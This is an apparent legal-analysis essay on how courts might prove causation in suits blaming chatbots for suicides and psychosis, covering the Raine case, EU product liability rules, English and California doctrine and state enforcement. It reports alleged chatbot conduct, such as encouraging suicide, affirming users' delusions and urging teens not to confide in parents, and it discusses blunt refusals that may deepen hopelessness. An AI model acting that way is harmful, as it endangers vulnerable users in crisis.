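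Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that if specialists cannot tell which patients will die by suicide, lawyers should not be confident about why somebody did. It draws on a New York Times profile of the psychiatrist Igor Galynker, who has lost three patients to suicide in nearly 40 years of practice. None of them had told him they meant to harm themselves. According to one review of the research, about half of those who died by suicide had denied any such intent in the preceding week or month.

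However, explaining a death is different from predicting one. An investigator can often explain why a bridge fell without having been able to predict when it would. Clinicians also fail to predict suicide partly because patients conceal their thoughts, whereas Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin wrote theirs down at length. Techdirt's own example of an unforeseen crisis helps the claimants in one respect. Marisa Russello had not been planning to harm herself but became desperate within an evening. Her attempt was interrupted, and nine years later she was alive to describe it. If crises can arrive that quickly and pass, an interruption can save a life without curing the underlying despair.

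Miers (2026), in *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, adds that users in the current suits had shown warning signs before they ever used a chatbot. That fairly described the best-known cases in May 2026, but the Habib family has since alleged that Mathias had no such history. Miers also cites the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, which explains that people in a suicidal crisis think less flexibly and lose their normal ways of coping, so intervention is much harder. A defence expert could use this to question whether a forced stop on the last night would have saved Adam. The Raines could use the same evidence to emphasise March, when there was still time to intervene. It also weakens OpenAI's argument that Adam failed to take reasonable care, since failing to seek help may be part of the crisis.

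Clay Calvert argues that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. If courts agree, most of the claims would fail, many of them before a jury considered causation, unless the claimants could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for unlawful incitement. A company could then owe nothing even if it had caused a death in fact. Calvert says the Character.AI settlements left both this question and causation open, and adds that claimants could gain if psychiatrists ever recognised "AI psychosis" as a disorder. Recognition would give expert witnesses an agreed condition to discuss, though they would still need evidence that chatbots bring it on.

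### The people chatbots may have helped

Some users will die by suicide even if every reply they receive is a good one. In Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), the suicide specialist Stacey Freedenthal notes that roughly 10 percent of Americans who die by suicide have seen a mental health professional in the previous week, and nobody assumes that the professional was to blame. About 720,000 people died by suicide worldwide in 2023, and ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users in October 2025, about a tenth of the world's population. If those users died by suicide at the world average rate, about 72,000 of them would die that way each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Users differ from the world average in age and country, so the real figure could be well above or below that. But 11 deaths had been publicly linked to chatbots by December 2025, and that number alone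 does not prove that chatbots caused any of them. The families answer that they rely on what the chatbot wrote to the person who died, which coincidence does not explain.

Defenders of chatbots go further and argue that the systems save lives. The study they cite most is *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,006 adult students in late 2021. All had used Replika, a companion app, for more than a month. Thirty of them, or 3 percent, wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide, though they had not been asked about suicide. One said the app was "solely responsible" on at least one occasion. Among the other 976, about 23 percent said that Replika had stimulated their relationships with people and 8 percent said that it had displaced them, while the rest did not say. These answers are some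 evidence against the idea that companion chatbots usually isolate their users.

The thirty reports deserve to be taken seriously, but they cannot show how many deaths the app prevented. The survey had no comparison group of students without Replika, and each of the thirty had to judge what would have happened without the app, the same kind of question that courts find difficult. The researchers recruited from a list of the app's users and gave each participant a $20 gift card. According to 404 Media, one user posted an invitation that came from Replika itself. People who had given up on the app within a month could not take part, nor could anyone who had died. Maples and colleagues warned of selection bias and called for further study.

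Clinical psychologists had written scripts for Replika's therapeutic exchanges, and the app immediately referred anyone who used keywords about suicide to a crisis line. In some ways, this made Replika closer to the safer design the Raines want than to the ChatGPT they are suing over. The survey is therefore better evidence that a carefully scripted chatbot can help users than that GPT-4o helped them.

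There are also many personal accounts, and one is a real difficulty for the claimants. Freedenthal describes an anonymous software engineer who showed ChatGPT her suicide note. It disputed her reasons for dying one by one, using what she had told it in earlier conversations, and she credits it with saving her life. Memory and a warm manner are among the features that the Raines call defects. If those features sometimes keep people alive, removing them to protect users might leave some of those users less safe.

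In a lawsuit, such benefits count when a jury weighs a design's risks against its advantages for all users. When the jury decides whether the design caused one particular death, the only help that matters is the help the user who died received. Suppose a chatbot prevents 30 suicides and causes 10. A study of total deaths would find it protective, yet it is still a but-for cause of the ten. A surgeon who has saved a hundred patients is likewise liable for the careless operation that kills the next. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT comforted Adam in the autumn and that without it he might have died sooner. His parents can largely avoid that argument by comparing the real ChatGPT with a safer one rather than with no chatbot.

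### What liability might do to people in crisis

In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh argue that liability could harm future users. They say a company facing liability for any conversation later linked to a death will protect itself by repeating the crisis line number or ending the conversation. Some users would take this as rejection, and people who avoid therapists and hotlines for fear of police involvement would lose the one place where they speak freely. They suggest that lawmakers consider a legal shield like Section 230, the American statute that protects online platforms from most claims over what their users post. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* agrees and argues that such a shield would let companies invest in better detection and in handing users over to trained people.

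They may be right about the incentives, but this is an argument about what the law should be, and it gives a jury no reason to think that ChatGPT did not contribute to Adam's death. If a legislature accepted the argument, families could lose even with perfect proof of causation.

One factual claim in the policy argument does bear on causation. Miers and Yeh say that a blunt referral, or cutting someone off, can trigger shame and deepen hopelessness. If so, the bare refusal of 2022 might have made things worse for Adam, and the Raines would do better to propose something more humane. In Psychiatric Times (2025), the clinician Whiteside described a chatbot that first judges how urgent the danger is. In an acute crisis, it would offer to connect the user to the crisis line and keep suggesting ways to lower the stress during the call.

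A chatbot like that neither encourages the user nor abandons him, and Miers accepts that companies can reasonably be expected to avoid conversations that encourage suicide or provide methods. The two sides hardly disagree on that narrow point about chatbot behaviour. OpenAI can still argue that Adam would have died however the chatbot behaved, and to answer that, his parents will need evidence about Adam himself as well as about good practice.

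## The reformers' view: change what has to be proved, or who has to prove it

Adam's parents can get some of the evidence they need only from OpenAI, which holds the test results and the history of changes to the model. They also need evidence of what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had answered differently, and none exists. Reformers, including European legislators, English judges, American law professors and state attorneys general, think it unfair that claimants bear both difficulties. Several of their remedies began with industrial disease or faulty medicines, and courts would have to adapt them to chatbots.

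The two difficulties need different remedies. If the developer holds the evidence, a court can order disclosure and draw conclusions against a developer that refuses. If nobody holds it, the law needs a rule for which side loses when the cause stays unknown.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

The most thorough reform is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a law that member states carry out through their own legislation. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so no court has yet decided a claim under it. Courts will have to decide when a new model inside an existing service counts as a new product.

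The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It defines "product" to include software, while California courts have yet to settle whether software counts as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. Compensation covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A diagnosed psychosis would qualify, but loneliness or distress without a diagnosis probably would not.

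Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but if they present enough facts to make a claim plausible, they can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical material in a form that others can understand. American claimants already have broad rights to the other side's documents, so this part of the directive brings European law closer to California's.

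Article 10 also sets out several presumptions, which are conclusions a court must draw once the claimant has proved something easier, unless the defendant rebuts them. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. None of these presumptions helps the claimant prove causation, and the claimant can use the malfunction rule only after proving that the malfunction caused the damage.

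Two other presumptions concern causation. Under one of them, the court presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". This works well for a faulty battery and a burn. In a chatbot case, the claimant still has to show general causation, which means showing that psychosis, for instance, is a typical result of a design that agrees with whatever the user believes.

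The last presumption applies when, even after disclosure, the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" of proof and shows that the defect or the causal link is "likely". The court must then presume the defect, the link or both. The main example of such a difficulty is technical or scientific complexity. The European Union's reason for easing the burden, quoted in National Law Review, is that manufacturers "are better informed than the injured person".

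Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes two rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice had already moved in this direction. In 2015 the court held that a pacemaker could count as defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. By the same reasoning, tests of a model version might prove a defect without an expert having to explain each reply. In 2017, in *Sanofi Pasteur*, the court allowed national judges to rely on serious, specific and consistent evidence to infer that a vaccine had caused an illness, even without scientific consensus.

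The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025. It would have had courts presume a link between a company's fault and the AI system's output, but the claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the harm. The presumption would have helped a family like the Raines link OpenAI's choices to ChatGPT's replies, but they would have had to link the replies to the death without it.

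Some of OpenAI's arguments in *Raine* would be weaker under the 2024 directive. A company cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability, so a breach of the terms of use would not be a defence by itself. Nor can a company have an award reduced because a third party's failure to act also contributed to the harm, as OpenAI says of the people around Adam. The injured person's own fault can still reduce the award, even to zero. A company also avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard for OpenAI to prove if the defect was the weakening of safeguards in long conversations, which it described publicly in August 2025.

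### The hard-case presumption in an invented claim

Suppose a company releases a chatbot in March 2027, and Anna, a 24-year-old in Vienna, starts using it that month. By June she believes that strangers are sending her coded messages, and the chatbot has repeatedly told her that she is right. In July a hospital diagnoses her with a psychotic disorder. Her uncle has the same disorder, and she slept badly all spring.

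The diagnosis satisfies the requirement of medically recognised harm. Anna gives the court her chat log and medical records, which make the claim plausible. The court then orders the company to disclose its tests of long conversations. The tests show that the model agreed with delusional statements far more often than the previous version did. The court finds that the chatbot was defective, so Anna does not need a presumption of defectiveness.

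Anna first tries the presumption about typical damage. The company's expert testifies that research on chatbots and psychosis is too recent for anyone to call psychosis a typical result of this defect, and the court agrees. Anna then turns to the presumption for hard cases, arguing that no expert can cleanly separate the chatbot's effect from her inherited risk and lack of sleep, or say how she would have responded to a better chatbot. The court accepts that these difficulties are excessive.

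Anna must now show that the causal link is likely. Her psychiatrist estimates a 0.6 probability that she would have stayed well without the defect, based on the timing and on how closely her delusions followed the chatbot's suggestions. Austrian courts ordinarily expect a high probability, so 0.6 would not be enough. But it is enough to show that the link is likely, so the court presumes causation.

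The directive still lets the company rebut the presumption. The company might find that Anna had written to her sister about coded messages in January, before she had an account. That would be strong evidence that the illness began without the chatbot, though Anna could reply that the chatbot made it worse. The directive sets no standard for rebuttal, so national courts will have to decide whether raising a serious doubt is enough or whether the company must prove that Anna would have become just as ill anyway. A company held to the stricter standard will usually fail, for the same reason that Anna could not prove the opposite.

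In Ireland, where civil courts use the balance of probabilities, Anna would have won with a probability of 0.6 even without the presumption. The presumption could help an Irish claimant only if "likely" included probabilities of 50% or less, which would stretch the word's ordinary meaning. The rule may therefore matter most in countries with a higher standard of proof than California's.

Critics can object that the presumption is too easy to trigger. Almost any claim about a language model's effect on someone's mind is scientifically complex, so the first condition may exclude few claimants. A court can also presume both the defect and the causal link. If each has a probability of 0.6 and they are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.36. Ordinary trials carry a similar risk when a jury considers each element separately, but there the claimant must prove each one fully.

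The objection becomes stronger if courts do accept a lower probability. Suppose they applied the presumption at a probability of 0.4, and a hundred people brought claims of exactly that strength which the company could not rebut. The company would have to compensate all hundred, though the defect had harmed only about 40 of them. Under the ordinary rule, all hundred would lose, including those 40. The presumption therefore produces about 60 wrong results and the ordinary rule about 40, so reformers need a reason other than accuracy to prefer the presumption. They have a good one if the company holds the missing evidence, because the presumption encourages the company to produce it. If nobody can know what would have happened without the defect, reformers have to argue that leaving an injured person uncompensated is worse than making a company pay for harm it did not cause.

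### Material contribution in English law

English judges have developed a rule for some harms with several causes. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw*, a steelworker developed pneumoconiosis, a lung disease, after inhaling silica dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. He could not prove that he would have stayed well without the dust from that source, but the House of Lords held in 1956 that he could recover damages because it had made a material (more than negligible) contribution to the disease.

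*Bailey v Ministry of Defence*, a 2008 decision of the Court of Appeal, is closer to a chatbot case. Clinicalnegligence.blog's *Material Contribution and Holmes v Poeton Holdings Limited* (2023) recounts that poor medical care and an illness that was nobody's fault both weakened a patient. She was too weak to protect her airway when she vomited, and suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage. She won her case, although nobody could say how much of the weakness came from each source, only that each part was material.

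Two influences can also add to a user's despair, which can lead to an indivisible harm such as death. An English court that followed *Bailey* could ask whether the chatbot contributed more than trivially to the despair. The family would not have to prove that the user would have lived without the chatbot, so evidence of years of earlier illness would help the company less.

Later judges disagreed about how far the rule extends. In 2010 and 2016 the Court of Appeal confined it to divisible diseases, which get a little worse with each further exposure. In *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023) it held that the rule covers indivisible diseases too. Parklane Plowden's *Holmes v Poeton* (2023) explains that Mr Holmes developed Parkinson's disease after working with trichloroethylene, a toxic solvent, and that doctors do not understand well how the disease arises. Crown Office Chambers' *The material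 contribution test and indivisible injury* (2023) describes the result as only a partial exception to the but-for test, because a claimant must first prove general causation. Holmes lost because he proved neither that the solvent could cause Parkinson's disease nor that it had contributed to his own.

Lord Justice Stuart-Smith explained the second failure with an example, which the case note *A Source of Material Confusion* (2025) quotes. A patient has 100 units of a type of brain cell and becomes ill because he has lost 70. If the solvent destroyed 35 of those 70, a court could easily find a material contribution, but if it destroyed only one, the answer would be less obvious. In the real case, nobody could say whether the solvent had destroyed none, 70 or some number in between.

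Whether the patient needs the special rule depends on how much loss it takes to cause the disease. If the disease begins at a loss of 70 units, the but-for test is enough, because he would have stayed well after losing only 35. If it begins at 30, the 35 units he lost for other reasons would have made him ill anyway, and only a material contribution rule could make the employer liable. A user whose illness alone would have led to suicide is like the patient in this second case. The Court of Appeal deliberately left cases with more than enough causes for a later decision, so *Holmes* does not guarantee that the user's family would win.

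A family with saved messages might still find it easier than Holmes did to prove individual contribution. He had no direct evidence of what the solvent did to his brain, whereas a user's own words may show that a reply affected them. The family would have more trouble proving general causation, which an English court would require first.

*A Source of Material Confusion* also objects that a defendant that materially contributes to an indivisible injury is liable for all of it, even if nobody can measure the contribution. The note argues that this blurs the line between material contribution and a separate exception, which English courts created for asbestos cancers, for defendants that merely increased a risk. It adds that the Privy Council and two leading scholars have tried to explain *Bailey* using a version of the but-for test. If they are right, material contribution helps claimants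 less than it seems to. But Stuart-Smith rejected that reading as "liable to cause confusion", so for now the lower English courts should treat the rule as an exception to the but-for test.

### Moving the burden, or paying for a lost chance

American courts have relaxed proof of causation as well. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ramakrishnan points out that judges often ease the burden when the ordinary rules would defeat a whole class of deserving claimants. This is a reply to scholars who think that claimants will rarely be able to prove that an AI developer's carelessness caused their injury.

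Some courts apply a "heeding presumption" in failure-to-warn cases, assuming that people would have followed a proper warning. In a case like *Raine*, this would spare the parents from proving that they would have acted on a warning. They would still have to prove that Adam would have lived if they had restricted his use of ChatGPT.

A broader rule comes from *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 decision about a woman who developed a lung disease after taking an excessive dose of a prescribed drug. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. Under this rule, a jury could infer causation if a chatbot company carelessly increased the risk of suicide and a user then died that way. But the disease in *Zuchowicz* was so rare that coincidence was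 an unlikely explanation. Suicide is much more common, so the inference is weaker.

Sometimes a court goes further and moves the burden of persuasion to the defendant. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court made the hotel disprove causation, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness.

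The families in the coordinated ChatGPT cases can cite *Haft*, since it is California law, but they are missing a different kind of evidence. A chat log records much of what happened, but not what would have happened if OpenAI had acted differently. OpenAI's carelessness, if there was any, did not destroy that evidence. *Haft* would fit better if a company had failed to keep the conversations. Joshua Enneking's family might also argue that a human reviewer, like the lifeguard, could have helped him and later testified.

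Ramakrishnan discusses another rescue case, *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962). A ship's captain did not search for a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours before his crewmates noticed he was missing. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, so under the ordinary test the court could have refused any compensation, but it ordered full damages.

Some courts take a middle course and award damages for the lost chance. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts doctor failed to diagnose cancer in a patient who then had a 37.5 percent chance of survival, and the court allowed the patient's family that share of the full damages. The English House of Lords refused to do this in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), and California's appeal courts have also rejected damages for a lost chance of survival. The families in the San Francisco cases would therefore have to persuade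 a higher court or the legislature to change the law.

The loss-of-chance remedy redefines the injury as the lost chance of survival, so the claimant has to prove only that the defendant reduced that chance. If a safer chatbot would have given a user a 40 percent chance of living and the actual one gave him none, his family would receive 40 percent of full damages. Under the ordinary rule, they would receive nothing. Cancer doctors can take such figures from the survival rates of similar patients. Nobody has comparable figures for users whose chatbot ended a conversation or alerted a parent, so the size of the award would depend on an expert's guess.

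The rule can also make companies pay too much if courts still award full damages on the stronger claims. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the chatbot caused the death in each of ten cases, and a 40 percent chance in each of another ten, with a loss of $1 million per case. On average, the chatbot caused ten of the twenty deaths. Under the ordinary rule, the company pays $10 million, all of it to the first group. A rule that pays everyone in proportion costs the same, with $6 million going to the first group and $4 million to the second. But if the first group still gets full damages and the second gets 40 percent, the company pays $14 million for $10 million of harm, a fault shared by any reform that only increases payments to claimants.

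### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan's main proposal concerns fault. If a model behaves egregiously, for instance by encouraging a user to kill himself or confirming the delusions of someone who is plainly psychotic, he would let the claimant reach the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Judges already reason this way when a product fails in a way that a sound one would not, and he would extend the idea to negligence. The jury could still decide that the developer had taken reasonable care.

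Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the behaviour would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or whether it violated a clear expectation of safety. Encouraging suicide would count under either definition. The rule would save a family the cost of finding an expert on how OpenAI trained and tested its model. He thinks such experts are scarce because many have worked for the leading AI companies, own their shares or depend on them for access to models.

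The doctrine does not presume causation, so a family that proves a malfunction still has to show that the encouragement contributed to the death. Ramakrishnan would excuse the family from proving fault "assuming that causation can be sufficiently established".

Inferring fault from a malfunction may even make one causal question less clear. In negligence, the careless part of the defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, so the Raines would have to show what longer safety testing would have changed. A malfunction suggests that the developer did something wrong but doesn't identify what, so the jury may not know what the developer should have done differently. Ramakrishnan infers that the developer either missed a precaution that would have revealed the risk or released the model knowing about it. If the second is assumed, the family can compare what happened with what would have happened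 if the company had not released the model.

He does expect strong evidence of fault to help indirectly with causation. A jury usually decides both in a single verdict, and judges tend to be more lenient about causation when the defendant's wrongdoing is clear. His example is a child with an existing mental illness who dies by suicide after using a chatbot. The evidence on causation may be so unclear that the judge would have little basis for sending the case to a jury without a relaxed rule such as the one in *Zuchowicz*. A proven malfunction could therefore matter a great deal in practice, but the family would still need the relaxed rule to overcome the gap in the evidence on causation.

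Ramakrishnan worries about over-deterrence, because AI companies do not collect all the public benefits of their products and heavy liability can lead them to withhold useful features. Partly for this reason, he prefers negligence to a general rule of strict liability, and he would let judges dismiss weak claims early. He also warns that companies may avoid testing for harm, or disclosing it, if the results could later serve as evidence of causation. Courts could reduce that incentive by relaxing the rules of proof most in cases against companies that had failed to investigate. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against such companies, but concludes that government also needs to regulate AI developers before harm occurs.

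### Claims under statutes, and claims by states

A legislature can give people a claim that does not require proof of what caused a death. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a law on companion chatbots that the governor approved in October, partly does this. Operators must maintain a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

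Anyone who suffers "injury in fact as a result of a violation" can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees and a court order. The words "as a result of" mean that plaintiffs must still prove causation, so parents who want full compensation for a death would have to prove that the missing protocol or reminder led to it. The law makes the but-for comparison more definite by specifying what the operator should have done. That may not help much if the violation was a missing reminder, since few juries would believe that a notice every three hours would have saved a suicidal teenager.

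The fixed sum makes more difference in smaller cases, because a user who proves some injury from a violation need not prove the injury's dollar value. Courts will have to decide how slight an injury can be and how to count violations. If each missed reminder counts separately, a minor who talked to a chatbot for seven hours a day on 50 days, without any reminders, could claim for 100 violations, or $100,000.

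Such totals worry companies. *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, which the law firm Crowell & Moring published before the bill passed, warned that the definition of a companion chatbot was broad enough to cover many websites. The final version excludes bots that companies use only for customer service, productivity or technical assistance. That answers part of the objection, but the exclusion may not cover a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, which has many other uses.

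State attorneys general can avoid the question of individual causation more completely. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of breaking their consumer protection laws (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that OpenAI claimed without basis that its products were safe. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

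Under laws of this kind, a state can generally seek penalties for a deceptive claim without proving that it injured a particular person. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, violence and delusions, but they can use those examples to show that the safety claims were false, and a dangerous reply is evidence of that whether or not anyone acted on it. Arizona alleges, for example, that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. Its lawyers could prove this from conversations alone, while the Raines also have to prove how such advice affected Adam.

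OpenAI responds that it has built safeguards for teenagers, who on average spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and mostly use it for learning or other productive purposes. Those figures may help the company defend general statements about safety. But they are weak evidence about the few teenagers who use ChatGPT for hours, and the average can stay low even if those users do badly.

The objection about liability without proven cause is weaker against these suits, because a penalty punishes the deception and is not meant to measure anyone's injury. But penalties for each violation can add up to far more than the harm a company has done. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A large total could also push OpenAI to settle before any court had examined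 the evidence. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures in a settlement with nearly every state, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media.

A penalty would go to the state, and a finding that OpenAI had misled the public would not establish why any particular user died. Florida's suit also includes negligence and strict liability claims, and the state would have to prove causation to win damages on them.

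## What the chatbot's conduct is compared with

To win damages for a death, Florida and the families normally have to pass the but-for test. Judges relax the test for some harms with several causes, but lawyers can argue over whether these include a suicide that follows illness, bereavement and months of chatbot conversation. They can also argue over what to imagine in place of the chatbot's conduct. Whether a claim succeeds can depend on that choice, even if everyone agrees about what happened.

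### From two fires to the Third Restatement

The exception to the but-for test grew out of cases about fires. According to Jacob Anderson's evidence, a locomotive set fire to a bog beside his land in Minnesota in August 1918. The fire smouldered until 12 October, when it flared up and burned his property shortly before one of the great fires then crossing the region arrived. The railway company blamed fires of unknown origin. If either fire would have destroyed the property by itself, the company is not liable under the but-for test, because Anderson would have lost the property anyway.

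In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co.* (1920), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a verdict of $2,162.83 for Anderson. It held that a railway could not escape liability by showing that its fire had united with another "of no responsible origin" if its own fire was a "material element" in the destruction.

Wisconsin's judges were more cautious than Minnesota's. In *Kingston v. Chicago & N.W. Ry. Co.*, they held each of two negligent parties liable for the whole loss when either party's negligence would have been enough to cause it. In chatbot cases, the other cause will often be an illness or a bereavement, for which nobody is to blame, so a family suing would want Minnesota's rule.

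The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and academics, publishes influential summaries of the common law called Restatements. The Second Restatement of Torts (1965) used the phrase "substantial factor" to deal with cases like Anderson's. Under section 432(1), negligent conduct was not a substantial factor if the harm would have happened anyway, which is the but-for test. Section 432(2) made an exception for cases where two active forces were each sufficient to cause the harm, even if one of them was nobody's fault.

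In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court described decades of confusion caused by using the phrase "substantial factor" for both the rule and its exception. Laura Doull died after a nurse practitioner failed to diagnose blood clots in her lungs. The jury found the nurse negligent but decided that the negligence had not caused her death, apparently because it believed an expert who testified that the disease was already too advanced. Doull's family argued that the jury should have received a substantial factor instruction because there were several possible causes. The court disagreed and abandoned the phrase, but did not decide whether to keep it in cases involving asbestos and other toxic substances.

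The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court thought the phrase "substantial factor" could mislead jurors. Some might excuse a necessary cause because it seemed small, while others might see "substantial" carelessness and impose liability without asking whether it had made any difference. The second danger is real in the chatbot cases, where some of the alleged replies are shocking enough that a jury might reach a verdict without considering causation. The court also reported that more than two-thirds of American jurisdictions appear to require but-for causation in most cases.

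The American Law Institute had already returned to the older language in a draft of section 26 of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, under which conduct is a factual cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. Section 27 makes an exception for multiple sufficient causes. If two acts occur, and each would have been a but-for cause of the same harm at the same time without the other, both count as factual causes. Section 36 lets a court excuse a defendant whose contribution was trivial, but on grounds of scope of liability rather than factual cause.

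Sebok (2024) reads section 27 as clearly adopting the rule in *Anderson*, even where the other sufficient cause is innocent. But the section settles only whether the defendant was a cause. Sebok explains in *Damages* that the Institute left the division of the loss to a later part of the Restatement. A family might therefore prove causation under section 27 and still face an argument about how much a person had lost if the same harm was coming anyway. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2022), which was writing about claims over COVID-19 infections, some people were urging the Institute to drop this exception to the but-for test.

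### California's version

California still uses the phrase "substantial factor", which Massachusetts abandoned. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), the Supreme Court of California considered the death of Damechie Mitchell, a 12-year-old who could not swim and drowned on an outing with neighbours. The jury found the neighbours negligent but decided that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of his death. The court thought it reasonably probable that this term had misled the jurors, who may have looked for whatever was closest to the death in time or space. In one experiment, 23 percent of people had misunderstood the term, and some took it to mean "approximate cause". The court told trial judges to ask about substantial factors instead. This change helps families who sue over a suicide, since the closest cause of a suicide is the person's own act.

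The judges kept the but-for test, writing that the substantial factor test "subsumes" it, and they later had to explain what they meant in a dispute over a business deal. Michael and Deborah Viner had sold shares in their audiobook company on terms that turned out worse than they expected, and they blamed their lawyer. A jury awarded them $13.3 million, although they had not tried to prove that the buyer would have agreed to better terms. The Court of Appeal said they did not have to prove this, partly because a jury would have had to consider a "nearly infinite array of 'what-ifs'".

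In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), the Supreme Court of California wrote that causation always involves comparing what happened with a hypothetical alternative. The court rejected difficulty of proof as a reason to impose liability for a loss that proper care would not have prevented, and added that a claimant can rely on circumstantial evidence.

*Viner* is a serious obstacle for any family that asks a California court to relax the test because nobody can reconstruct how a different conversation would have gone. A negotiation is also a dialogue in which each offer depends on the one before, and the court still required the Viners to prove how a different one would have gone. One difference is that the Viners could have called the buyer as a witness.

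The Supreme Court of California had been more generous to claimants in asbestos cases. Workers often breathed in fibres from several companies' products, and medical science could not determine whose fibres had started a cancer. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the court held that a claimant need only show, in reasonable medical probability, that exposure to the defendant's product was a substantial factor contributing to the risk of cancer. *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), the model jury instruction for such cases, provides that the claimant proves this through expert testimony.

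A family might compare hundreds of chatbot replies to asbestos fibres, since nobody can identify the one that did the damage, but the two kinds of case lack different evidence. Doctors already knew that asbestos causes cancer, and the uncertainty was about whose asbestos it had been. In most chatbot cases the source of the messages is known, but it is uncertain whether such messages cause suicide at all and whether the user would otherwise have lived. *Rutherford* would help Zane Shamblin's parents more, because they say he was using several AI products, but they would still need to establish general causation first, as they would under the English rule on material contribution.

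For most other injuries, California judges use the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025). Under this instruction, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm in a way that was more than remote or trivial. An optional last sentence states the but-for test. Omitting that sentence in an ordinary case may be an error, but a judge should omit it if independent causes would each have been enough to cause the harm.

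Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor in causing the harm. The Judicial Council wrote this instruction for negligence, so a judge would have to adapt it for the families' product liability claims.

The main jury instruction uses the word "remote", which jurors could misread. An appeal court accepted in an asbestos case that jurors may take the word to mean distant in time, and so might disregard exposures from many years earlier. Jurors in a chatbot case could likewise disregard conversations from the previous autumn, when, according to the families, the user first came to depend on the system.

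The but-for and substantial factor tests give the same answer in the great majority of cases. They differ over Anderson's fires, where either fire alone would have caused the damage, so neither was necessary. They can also seem to differ when a defendant's contribution was necessary but small. Defence lawyers have sometimes argued that such a contribution was not "substantial", but the Supreme Court of California regards this as a misuse of the test. According to a passage that the Judicial Council of California quotes, even "a very minor force that does cause harm is a substantial factor". If Adam Raine would have lived without ChatGPT's wrongful conduct, OpenAI cannot avoid liability by showing that his illness contributed far more to his death. The size of each contribution instead affects how a jury divides fault.

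### No chatbot, a safer chatbot, or an earlier end

A family could compare what happened with what would have happened if the user had never talked to a chatbot, if he had talked to a safer one, or if the same chatbot had ended the conversation at a particular point. The wrong the family alleges determines which comparison applies, so it cannot pick the one that gives it the best chance of winning.

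The rule follows from what "conduct" means in California's instruction. According to the Judicial Council of California, it means the culpable act or omission on which the claim rests, such as negligence or a product defect. The Council gives the counter-example of a woman whose alarm clock fails to go off, so she is late and happens to be at the scene of an accident. She would have been elsewhere if the alarm had worked, but owning a broken alarm clock is not a wrong. Offering a chatbot to the public is not a wrong either, so a family that sues over a defective design has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the same chatbot had been available without the defect.

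Car makers have argued for years that a crash would have caused the same injuries in a car without the alleged defect. In *Soule v. GM Corp.* (1994), a driver blamed a defect in her car for her broken ankles, and General Motors answered that the collision would have broken them in any car. The Supreme Court of California held that the jury should have heard a specific instruction on that theory. The comparison assumes that the collision still happened and removes only the defect. In a chatbot case, the equivalent is the same user, with the same troubles, talking to a system without the defect.

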